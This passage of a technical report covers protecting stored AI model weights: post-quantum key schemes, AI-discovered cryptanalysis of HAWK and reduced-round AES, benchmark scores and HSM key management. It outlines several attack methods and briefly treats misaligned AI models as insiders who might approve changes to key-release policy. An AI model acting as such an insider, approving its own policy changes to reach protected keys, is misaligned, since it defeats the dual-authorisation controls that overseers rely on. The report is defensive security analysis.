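An example with single numbers shows the cancellation. Let A = 1,000, s = 2 and e = −1, so that t = 1,999. To send the bit 1, the cluster picks y = 3, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 2. It gets u = 3,001 and v = 7,664, which is 1,006 modulo 3,329. The archive computes 1,006 − 2 × 3,001 = −4,996, which is 1,662 modulo 3,329. That is 3 away from 1,665, so the bit is 1. Anyone could find s in this example by trying values, but the real scheme has at least 512 secret coefficients mixed together.

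ML-KEM comes in three sizes:

| Version | NIST category | Public key | Ciphertext | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 1 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 5 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 32 bytes |

ML-KEM produces a new random secret, K, and unlike RSA can't directly encrypt an existing data key. The cluster therefore uses K as an AES-256 key to wrap the data key, stores the wrapped key with the ML-KEM ciphertext and deletes K. Even if a developer did this separately for all 707 data keys in Zhu and colleagues' example, the ciphertexts from ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, would add only 1.1 MB to a file of about 65 GB, so ciphertext size is no reason to choose a smaller version for stored weights.

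### Schemes based on other mathematics

ML-KEM keeps its keys small by using matrices with a regular structure, which a future attack might exploit. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices. The attack is far too slow to threaten ML-KEM, but it has increased interest in alternatives. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who reviewed the result, recommends using the highest security level an application can support and standardising more schemes with different designs.

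The table compares the main candidates at the highest security level.

| Scheme | Mathematics | Public key | Ciphertext | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattices | 1.6 KB | 1.6 KB | NIST standard since 2024 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | Unstructured lattices | 22 KB | 22 KB | Not chosen by NIST, recommended in Germany |
| HQC-5 | Error-correcting codes | 7 KB | 14 KB | Chosen by NIST in 2025 as a backup |
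| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes | About 1 MB | 208 bytes | Not chosen by NIST, recommended in Germany |

HQC hides a message among deliberate errors that only the owner of the private key can correct. NIST chose it for standardization in March 2025, and a migration guide on the website uinat lists the final standard for 2027. Classic McEliece uses a different kind of code and is based on a 1978 design, so cryptanalysts have had far longer to attack it than ML-KEM. NIST held off on standardizing it because its key is so large and because the international standards body ISO was already working on it.

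A one-megabyte public key hardly matters for an archive, because the developer installs it only once on each machine that saves checkpoints. Every wrapped key then needs only 208 bytes of McEliece ciphertext. The key's size is a nuisance for a web server, which must send it on every new connection. Stored weights may therefore be one of the best uses for Classic McEliece, provided the developer can find well-tested software and an HSM that supports it.

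### Combining two schemes

Hybrid key establishment runs two schemes side by side and derives one key from both secrets:

K = KDF(K₁ ‖ K₂ ‖ context)

KDF is a key derivation function. The context usually includes the public keys and ciphertexts, so that an attacker can't swap one of them unnoticed. Someone who knows K₁ but not K₂ can't predict K.

The most common version on the web, X25519MLKEM768, combines ML-KEM-768 with the elliptic curve X25519. The browser sends both public keys, 1,216 bytes in all, and the server answers with 1,120 bytes. Both sides join the two 32-byte secrets into a 64-byte string and feed it into TLS's normal key derivation. Mozilla reports that 52 per cent of the TLS connections Firefox starts have post-quantum protection.

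A hybrid for stored keys must require both schemes for decryption. If a developer instead wraps the data key separately with RSA and with ML-KEM and stores both results, a thief needs to break only the easier one. Old RSA-wrapped copies kept alongside new ML-KEM ones create the same weakness.

### Whether hybrids are necessary

Supporters of hybrids point to the short history of the new schemes. In 2022, an attack that took about an hour on one processor core broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process. A hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic curve scheme would have kept its users as safe as they were before adopting SIKE. Hybrids also protect against programming errors in new ML-KEM software. CIRG encourages hybrids. Anthropic also recommended them when it released its lattice results, in a statement that appears in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs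 in Cryptography*.

Germany's BSI has recommended using schemes such as ML-KEM only in combination with a classical scheme. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has taken much the same position for the current phase of the transition and expects to make these hybrids optional sometime after 2030.

The NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre are less keen on hybrids. In its CNSA 2.0 guidance, the NSA says it is confident enough in ML-KEM not to need them for security, and warns that they add complexity. The British agency accepts them as an interim measure but notes that they are harder to build and that organisations will later need a further migration to remove the classical part. Neither agency rules hybrids out, and the NSA's December 2026 advisory points to hybrid key exchange for TLS 1.3, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. CNSA 2.0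 still requires ML-KEM-1024, however, so the browsers' usual combination, which uses the smaller ML-KEM-768, does not comply.

The case for a hybrid is strong for connections between data centres, because the software exists, both major browser makers recommend it, and the curve adds only 32 bytes in each direction. The complexity argument is stronger when a developer has to design its own format for wrapped keys.

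An elliptic curve is a poor choice to combine with ML-KEM for long-term archives, because once somebody builds a quantum computer, the secrecy of the data key depends on ML-KEM alone. CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. Combining ML-KEM-1024 with Classic McEliece would follow that advice and could survive both a quantum computer and a serious weakness in structured lattices. A developer who must keep a model secret for decades has good reason to accept the extra engineering.

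Hybrid signatures are harder to justify because developers can stop accepting a signature scheme once they learn it is weak. Valsorda favours using the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA on its own, according to daily.dev.

### Using only symmetric keys

A developer can also avoid using public keys in storage. A root key inside an HSM wraps a set of wrapping keys, which wrap the data keys, with AES-256 at every level. A thief who copies the whole archive, including the wrapped keys, then has nothing to attack with Shor's algorithm. Each wrapped key takes up only about 40 bytes. For files that stay inside one organisation, this is the simplest protection against quantum computers, and it needs no new cryptographic algorithms.

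The difficulty is getting the keys to the machines that need them. Two sites can share a symmetric key only if somebody has delivered it in secret, for example by carrying it on a smart card. If every pair of n sites needs its own key, the number of keys is

n(n − 1) / 2

Twenty data centres would need 190 keys for each pair to share its own, and 10,000 servers would need about 50 million. A central key service reduces this to one key per server, but the service can then read everything and becomes a single point of failure.

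With symmetric wrapping, the training cluster also can't wrap a key using a secret that doesn't let it unwrap the key again. It can instead request each data key and a wrapped copy from a key service, provided the cluster has no permission to unwrap old keys. But this exchange normally travels over TLS, and an eavesdropper can record it, so a developer who relies on symmetric wrapping must still upgrade any connections that use elliptic curves.

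Replacing TLS's public-key exchange with a permanent shared key would solve this problem, but anyone who later stole the key could decrypt all the traffic they had recorded under it. To limit the damage, both sides can replace the key with a hash of itself after each session and delete the old one. They must then keep their keys synchronized, which is difficult with thousands of servers that restart often.

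Attestation is even harder to do without public keys. A new enclave shares no secret with the key service, so the service relies on the chip's signature to verify it. With symmetric keys, the chip maker would have to put a unique secret into every processor and share it with whoever checks the attestation reports, who could then also forge them.

A developer with a few fixed data centres can use a TLS 1.3 extension that combines a pre-shared key with a fresh public-key exchange. An eavesdropper must then obtain the shared key and also break the exchange. Staff could deliver 190 such keys by hand. Inference servers that start and stop constantly still need a public-key method, and hybrid ML-KEM is more practical for them.

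## What AI systems have found in cryptanalysis

AES and ML-KEM resist known attacks, and in 2026 AI systems began to find new ones. On 28 July, Anthropic published two attacks that its models had largely worked out themselves, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES. Four papers on lattices followed on 30 November. None of these results lets anyone decrypt a stored weight file, but they affect how long a developer can trust a cipher.

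### A symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its contest for additional signature schemes in May 2026, and HAWK was the only lattice-based one. A developer might one day have used HAWK to sign weight files, though not to encrypt them.

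A HAWK private key is a 2 × 2 matrix B, whose entries are polynomials in a number called ζ. The public key is

Q = B* · B

where B* is B with its rows and columns swapped and every ζ replaced by 1/ζ. An attacker who finds any matrix B′ with B′* · B′ = Q can forge signatures. That means searching a lattice for very short vectors, and the cost grows exponentially with the dimension of the search.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of this lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, which would halve HAWK's bits of security. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry from the public key. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to vetted organisations, found a way. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack:

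1. Let τ be the operation that replaces ζ with −ζ, so that 3 + 2ζ becomes 3 − 2ζ. The target is the matrix V = B⁻¹ · τ(B), which captures how the private key changes under τ.
2. The attacker can't compute V directly without B. But V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The solutions form a lattice with half the dimension of the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
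3. The attacker searches this smaller lattice and picks out V and −V with a simple test of odd and even coefficients.
4. V supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles' method then recovers a working private key.

Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only the replacement of ζ by 1/ζ. The table shows the effect on the two versions proposed for real use, with the computation required measured in logic gates.

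| | Search dimension | Cost before | Proven cost now | Estimated cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452, now 257 | 2^150 | At most 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, now 513 | 2^288 | At most 2^182 | 2^147 |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Only the estimates in the last column come close to a halving, but even the proven figure puts HAWK-512 far below the 2^143 gates that NIST's lowest security category requires.

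Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a target for cryptanalysts. They recovered the private keys for two public keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server. Anthropic estimates the expected work at 2^38 steps, down from 2^64.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's model prices. Several copies of the model worked together. One copy dropped the central idea too early, and another found how to make it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

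HAWK's designers received a description of the attack in June and reviewed it before publication. They could have doubled the key size to restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was small and fast. HAWK has since left NIST's process, according to Keyfactor, a company that sells certificate-management software. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

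Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found the result worrying because it needed no new mathematics. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), he describes it as a more thorough use of existing tools. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and the paper that pointed to the weakness was about a year old.

### A shortcut through seven rounds of AES

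The second result of July improves a meet-in-the-middle attack on AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds. The attacker first builds a huge table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce. The attacker then guesses part of the key, works inwards from known inputs and outputs, and looks up the result in the table. A match suggests that the guess is right.

In the best earlier version of the attack, one stage had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the "Möbius Bridge", that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other ways to speed up the attack. Overall, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier version, depending on how one measures running time.

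The remaining work is about 2^89 operations, according to Green. At 10^21 operations per second, the rate used earlier for key searches, a network would finish them in about a week. The attack also requires 2^105 chosen blocks, which no thief could obtain from a stolen file or a key service.

The gain is also weak evidence about the security of all 10 rounds. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) list the best attacks they know of on shortened AES, which take about 2^16 steps for 5 rounds, 2^40 for 6 and 2^100 for 7. The seventh round alone adds 60 bits of work, of which the new attack removes 8 to 10.

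The model's first runs concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need pushing, and the model rewrote its own working instructions so that it would look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three more substantive prompts, which contained no cryptography but told it not to switch to an easier cipher and to find something worth publishing. The effort produced about a billion tokens of output and, like the HAWK attack, cost about 100,000 dollars.

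Checking the result took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct, and the company also consulted academics. Green points out that nobody can run an attack of this size, so the speed-up is theoretical and might shrink once someone works out every detail. By contrast, anyone can run the published code for the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers a key.

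Anthropic has also reported preliminary attacks on other shortened ciphers, some with far larger gains. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, normally runs for 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the contest that AES won. The improvements against Salsa20 and SHA-1 were less than tenfold.

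Full LEA and full Serpent are still unbroken. But the contrast with AES suggests that AI systems will find the most weaknesses in ciphers that few people have studied, which is a good reason to encrypt weights with AES.

### A quantum attack that is faster only for enormous keys

The most prominent of the November papers is more relevant to stored weights because it concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, including some versions of the noisy equations that hide an ML-KEM key.

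Cryptographers classify attacks by how the work grows with the problem size, n. In a polynomial-time attack, the work grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, so doubling n multiplies the work by a constant. In an exponential attack, the work grows like 2^n, so doubling n squares it. In a quasi-polynomial attack, which falls between the two, the work grows like n^(c · log n), where the exponent rises slowly with n.

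Such a formula describes how the number of steps grows, but not where it starts. The table compares two hypothetical attacks, an exponential one that takes 2^(n/2) steps and a quasi-polynomial one that takes n^(16 · log₂ n) steps.

| n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,136 |

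At n = 256, the quasi-polynomial attack is slower than the other attack by a factor of 2^896. It is much faster at n = 16,384, but neither attack is close to feasible at that size.

ML-KEM is at the small end. Its polynomials always have 256 coefficients, and the three versions differ in how many polynomials make up the secret: two in ML-KEM-512, three in ML-KEM-768 and four in ML-KEM-1024. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time of the new attack, leaving out smaller factors, as

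n^(poly(k) · log n)

where k is the number of polynomials and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. The speed-up appears as n grows, but ML-KEM gains security by raising k and keeping n fixed. Because k sits in the exponent, each step up makes this particular attack much slower. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would quadruple the exponent.

CIRG calls the amount of computation this attack requires "galactic". Even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 with it. Better-known attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical.

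The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break ML-KEM itself. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The company called its result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in them later. Cloudflare concluded in its own analysis, published on 1 December, that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports.

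The other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices, the basis of FrodoKEM. Anthropic also found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure.

People had doubts about structured lattices before any AI system worked on them. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) drew attention to a quantum polynomial-time attack on Craig Gentry's system for computing on encrypted data, when it uses the same type of polynomials as ML-KEM. Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song had published the details in 2025. A polynomial-time attack is a stronger result than a quasi-polynomial one, but this attack does not break ML-KEM, whose equations pose a different problem.

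CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a result from OpenAI, which had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time in the worst case. The attacks are "slightly subexponential", so their running time grows a little more slowly than that of an exponential attack. As with Anthropic's algorithm, this growth rate alone doesn't show that anyone can break a key of practical size. But because of these attacks, doubts about structured lattices no longer depend entirely on quantum computers.

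All of this needs more checking. Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Lean confirms the proofs follow from the formal statements, but that only AI models have compared those statements with the papers, and no independent mathematician had checked the proofs by 1 December. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because the quantum computers in question don't exist yet, as Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits noted (reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). Claims in this field are sometimes refuted. On 31 July a paper by Simon described a quantum method that would have undermined ML-KEM, and three other researchers refuted it on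 15 August, according to Keyfactor.

### The rumour about RSA

No AI system had broken RSA, despite claims on social media before the papers appeared. Anthropic's papers deal with lattices, not with the factoring problem behind RSA. The suspicion about P-256 that followed the NSA's December warning is also a separate matter.

Anthropic shared its findings with several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. On 26 November *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", but added that it would not endanger deployed systems. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's new website. He later said that this was not an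 announcement and that the group was independent of the company (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, said publicly that the result did not concern RSA or threaten major cryptocurrencies. He later asked why Anthropic had left this explanation to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, dismissed the papers as a "nothingburger". Knodel blames the hype around AI and finds it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice set off much of the speculation.

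Kobeissi's complaint seems fair. Outside review before publication was sensible, but Anthropic could easily have added a sentence saying that RSA, AES and ML-KEM were safe to use. Rushing to replace RSA because of the rumour would at least have been useful, but a developer who kept RSA after concluding from the later headlines that ML-KEM was broken would have left their wrapped keys exposed to a far smaller quantum computer.

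Mumtaz's verdict goes too far. Martin reports that about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older scheme. A first sign of weakness in such a widely used scheme is worth knowing about, especially for a developer that must keep an archive secret for decades.

### Errors in cryptographic software

AI is likely to help attackers by finding programming errors well before it helps them by finding mathematical weaknesses in ciphers. A coding mistake can let an attacker with ordinary computers defeat a full-strength cipher. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. In each case the algorithm was sound, but the programmers had implemented it incorrectly.

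For stored weights, the worst errors weaken the ciphertext itself. If a bug in the random number generator leaves only 2^40 possible data keys, a computer that tests a billion keys per second could try them all in about 18 minutes, even if the file uses AES-256. A library that repeats nonces would do similar damage. Installing the corrected library protects only new files, so the developer must also re-encrypt the old ones under fresh keys.

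Other errors help only an attacker who can interact with a running system. If a library fails to check the authentication tag in some unusual case, someone who can replace a weight file could get a server to load altered weights. A thief who has only a copy of the file can't use this error, and patching the library removes the danger.

Fluri and colleagues' experiments show that faulty code is much easier to find than faulty mathematics. Their AI models broke 14 full-strength schemes for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. Ten had errors only in the designers' sample code. In EMBLEM, for instance, a faulty routine filled a matrix with zeros instead of random values. Two others had specifications so vague that a programmer could follow them faithfully and still produce an insecure version. Only the remaining two, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in their design.

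SpoC is an authenticated cipher for small devices. When both the message and its accompanying data are empty, one version skips the first scrambling step. An attacker who can choose the nonces can request two encryptions, one of an empty message, and work out the cipher's entire internal state from the results. The scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can then run it backwards to get the 128-bit key. Two models found this attack independently. KINDI, a lattice scheme for delivering keys, omits a final step that ML-KEM includes, in which the recipient repeats the sender's calculation. KINDI's designers had published a proof that the step was unnecessary, but Claude Mythos 5 found an attack that showed the proof was wrong.

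Sample code from rejected candidates has had much less testing than the libraries that servers use, so these numbers don't show how many errors a developer's own software contains. But they are a reason for a developer to take the cheap precaution of checking the code that generates its keys and nonces with the same kind of model before an attacker does.

### Scores on CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues, from four universities and Anthropic, built their benchmark mainly from schemes that had competed in four NIST contests. Of its 191 tasks, 49 use schemes with a known practical attack. The other 142 use schemes with no known attack fast enough for the test. Each of these schemes appears at full strength and usually in three weakened versions, for example with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

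An AI agent receives the scheme's source code and can send queries to a separate program that holds the secret key. It must write a script that wins a defined game, such as recovering the key or forging a tag, and the benchmark runs the script again with fresh secrets. If guessing would win half the time, the script must win at least 17 games out of 20, which random guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

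The July 2026 results below give the share of tasks solved. The agents had two hours per task except in the last column. For the two-hour figures, a task counts as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

| Tasks | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
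| Weakened: easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Weakened: medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Weakened: hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

Most of the successes against full-strength schemes exploit faulty sample code, so those figures are less alarming than they look. Among the weakened versions, eight or nine of each model's successes came from mistakes made in weakening the scheme. The benchmark also counts only attacks that somebody can run, so it can't measure attacks like those on AES and ML-KEM.

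Models usually found the right weakness but ran out of time to turn it into a working program. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 solved 57 more of the weakened and full-strength tasks, but failed 12 it had solved before. It had already found the weakness in about 49 of those 57 during the shorter run. After 8.9 hours, it also completed the attack on SIKE, a scheme that cryptographers broke in 2022.

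Models have improved quickly. Of the 49 schemes with known attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 9, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42. Some of these successes may come from memory, because most of the attacks are in published papers that the models could have seen in training.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether the models only remember known attacks by using AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack collects outputs that depend on the same secret but use different public values, and the published method needs as few as 11. No model reproduced that method, but two recovered the secret from 25 outputs with a simpler trick that the paper does not contain. The models evidently do more than remember, but they did worse than the human experts on this problem.

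GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 are missing from the table because their safeguards blocked the tests. The scores also predate GPT-6 Astra, which researchers have since used to reduce the computing resources needed for quantum attacks on RSA.

### Forecasting how long a cipher will last

Anthropic sells the models that produced these attacks and chose which results to publish. In July it presented the strongest two and described some weaker ones, but didn't give a full count of failed attempts. Readers can't infer from a few successes how often an AI system finds a flaw when it looks for one. CIRG has urged laboratories to publish what they tried, which schemes they failed to break and how much effort they spent. A report that a million dollars' worth of searching had found no flaw in Classic McEliece would be more useful to the owner of an archive than another attack on a shortened cipher.

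Even so, these cases weaken the usual argument for trusting an old cipher, which is that experts have tried for decades to break it and made little progress. Only a small number of people have made those attempts. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding what an AI system found in 60 hours of computing, and many organisations can afford to spend 100,000 dollars on such work.

Green expects AI to help more in attacking public-key schemes than symmetric ciphers. Designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately leave little structure for a more intelligent attacker to exploit. Public-key schemes need mathematics with a convenient hidden structure, and too few people have studied it for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist. The evidence so far fits his view. AES lost 8 to 10 bits of security in a version that nobody uses, while the public-key scheme HAWK lost at least 42 bits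 at a size meant for real use.

Some ciphers may have no flaw to find, so faster research won't necessarily break every cipher sooner. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a scheme has a serious flaw, and that human researchers would have an even chance of finding it within 40 years if it exists. The table shows what happens if AI makes the search ten times faster.

| | Human researchers only | Ten times faster |
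|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break within 20 years | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Chance that a flaw remains if 10 years pass without a break | 8.5% | 1.9% |

The numbers are invented, but similar assumptions give the same pattern. Faster searches for attacks raise the risk in the early years, but a scheme that survives them deserves more trust than one that only people have examined. That extra trust depends on researchers publishing what they find. If a government or a criminal group runs the same search in secret, ten years without a published attack are much weaker evidence that the scheme is secure.

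Checking results could become the slow step for defenders. Anthropic took a week to produce the AES attack and nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and many plausible but wrong results would make real ones harder to spot. Attackers don't need a proof if their program recovers keys.

The time until a break, Z in Mosca's inequality, is therefore harder to estimate, and past progress supports only a wide range of values. This changes little for a frontier model that must stay secret for two years, because no attack published in 2026 comes close to breaking AES-256 or ML-KEM at full size. But a developer whose archive must stay secret for 20 years can no longer assume that public-key attacks will improve at the same pace as over the past 20 years.

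## Creating, storing, releasing and destroying the keys

Keys can leak at any point between their creation and their destruction, and a thief who has one doesn't need to break a cipher.

### Generating a key

An AES-256 key is 32 random bytes. A random number generator forms a seed from physical noise, such as tiny variations in timing, then expands the seed into as many bytes as programs request. Anyone who can guess the seed can recompute the keys.

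From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, left the running process's ID number as almost the only source of randomness for generating keys. That number had 32,768 possible values, so an attacker could list every key of a given type and length.

Clouds create a related risk because they often start many machines from one saved image. If the image includes the random number generator's internal state, two machines can produce the same "random" key. If the developer also makes nonces by numbering each file's chunks from zero, the nonces will repeat too, and an attacker could see where the two files differ.

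One safeguard is to XOR 32 random bytes from an HSM with 32 bytes from the server's own random number generator. If the two sources are independent, an attacker has to predict both.

### Storing the root key in an HSM

An HSM accepts a short list of commands, such as those to create a key or to wrap or unwrap a data key, and none of them should return the root key in readable form. Many HSMs erase their keys if somebody opens the case.

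A thief with a stolen password can still have the device unwrap one data key after another. The developer can limit the damage by giving each account only the commands it needs. For example, an inference service needs to unwrap the released model's data key, but not the data keys for that model's old checkpoints.

Limiting the rate of unwrap requests also helps. A thousand servers that each restart once a week need about six unwraps an hour, so the HSM could refuse a sudden surge in requests, although restarting all the servers after a power cut would cause a similar surge.

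Badly combined permissions can expose even the root key. Suppose an HSM allows a key, B, both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data. An intruder could use the HSM to wrap the root key under B, then decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data. The HSM would return the root key in plaintext because its rules permit both operations. To prevent this, the developer should restrict every key to one purpose and forbid exporting the root key under any key except the one reserved for backups.

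### Splitting the root key among several people

HSMs fail, so the developer needs a backup of the root key. A single copy in a safe is easy to lose, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. Adi Shamir's 1979 threshold scheme divides a key into n shares, any k of which are enough to recover it. Fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key.

To require three shares out of five, the developer uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola and two don't. The secret is the parabola's value at zero, and the other two coefficients are random. For the secret 11, working with remainders modulo 17, the formula might be

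f(x) = 11 + 4x + 7x² mod 17

The five shares are the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 5, 13, 1, 3 and 2. The holders of the first three can compute

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 15 − 39 + 1 = −23

which is 11 modulo 17. The holders of only the first two know that the secret is f(3) − 24 modulo 17. But f(3) could be any of 17 values, and each gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing. Real systems use much larger numbers or split each byte of the key separately. The scheme doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem, so a quantum computer wouldn't help them either.

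The choice of k and n sets the balance between the risks of theft and loss. The table assumes that each share has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 10 per cent chance of being lost over 20 years.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that the developer loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 10% |
| Three full copies | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any 2 of 5 shares | 2.3% | 0.05% |
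| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 shares | 0.003% | 8% |
| Any 4 of 9 shares | 0.06% | 0.006% |

The percentages are invented, and they assume that shares are lost or stolen independently, although one fire or one corrupt manager could affect several. Even so, a four-of-nine scheme protects better than three-of-five against both loss and theft, but it requires managing more custodians.

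For a model in service, theft is a greater danger than losing the key, because the running servers still have the decrypted weights and the developer can probably encrypt them again. For an archived model, losing the key usually means losing the model. Anthropic, for one, has promised to preserve its archived models for as long as the company exists.

There is little reason to keep an old general model secret once free models have overtaken it, so requiring two of five key shares would suit it better than requiring four. A hospital might well prefer permanently losing a model fine-tuned on patients' notes to having it leak. A retired model with rare dangerous abilities is the hardest case, because its developer may want both to preserve it and to keep it secret for decades. Finding nine custodians seems worth the trouble for such a model.

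Custodians should combine their shares inside a replacement HSM, not on a laptop, because whoever controls the machine gets the whole root key. They should also rehearse the recovery regularly, since a share on a smart card is useless if its holder has forgotten the PIN. When a custodian leaves, the developer can issue new shares from a new parabola, but any three old shares still recover the same root key, so the developer must collect and destroy the old shares or change the root key.

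### Requiring two people for dangerous commands

A split backup does not control the HSM's daily use, so the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for dual authorisation, in which two people must approve certain commands, especially those involving the most sensitive models or their keys. At least one of them must have the draft's highest level of clearance. The developer can enforce this with an approval system or by giving each person part of a secret.

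The developer can automate key release under a fixed policy, because having two people approve every server restart is impractical. The developer can still require two people to approve changing that policy, exporting a key or destroying one. Policy changes need particular care, because an attacker who adds their own program to the approved list will get the data key through the normal process.

Dual authorisation fails if the two people collude or if one person controls both accounts. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models among the possible insiders. An AI agent that can propose a change to the release policy should not be able to approve it.

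### How many files one key should cover

A program holds the data key in memory while it encrypts a file. A crash report or debugging log can preserve a readable copy long after the program has wrapped the key, so the program should keep the key out of both and erase it from memory promptly.

A data key that leaks this way exposes every file encrypted with it. The table is based on a model like the largest K2-Horizon, with one final version and 68 checkpoints, each counted as a single file.

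| Arrangement | Files a leaked data key opens | Files a leaked wrapping key opens |
|---|---|---|
| One data key for everything | 69 | 69 |
| One data key per file, one wrapping key | 1 | 69 |
| One data key per file, separate wrapping keys for the final model and the checkpoints | 1 | 1 or 68 |

The third arrangement is the best of these. One of its two wrapping keys is more exposed because the inference service uses it every day, but that key opens only the model that the servers already have in plaintext. Giving every checkpoint its own wrapping key would add little protection if the same HSM held all the keys and the same staff managed them.

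If files share a wrapping key, an account with permission to open one model could submit the wrapped data key of another to the key service. The service can detect the mismatch and refuse the request if the authentication tag on each wrapped key also covers the model's name and version.

### Releasing a key to an attested server

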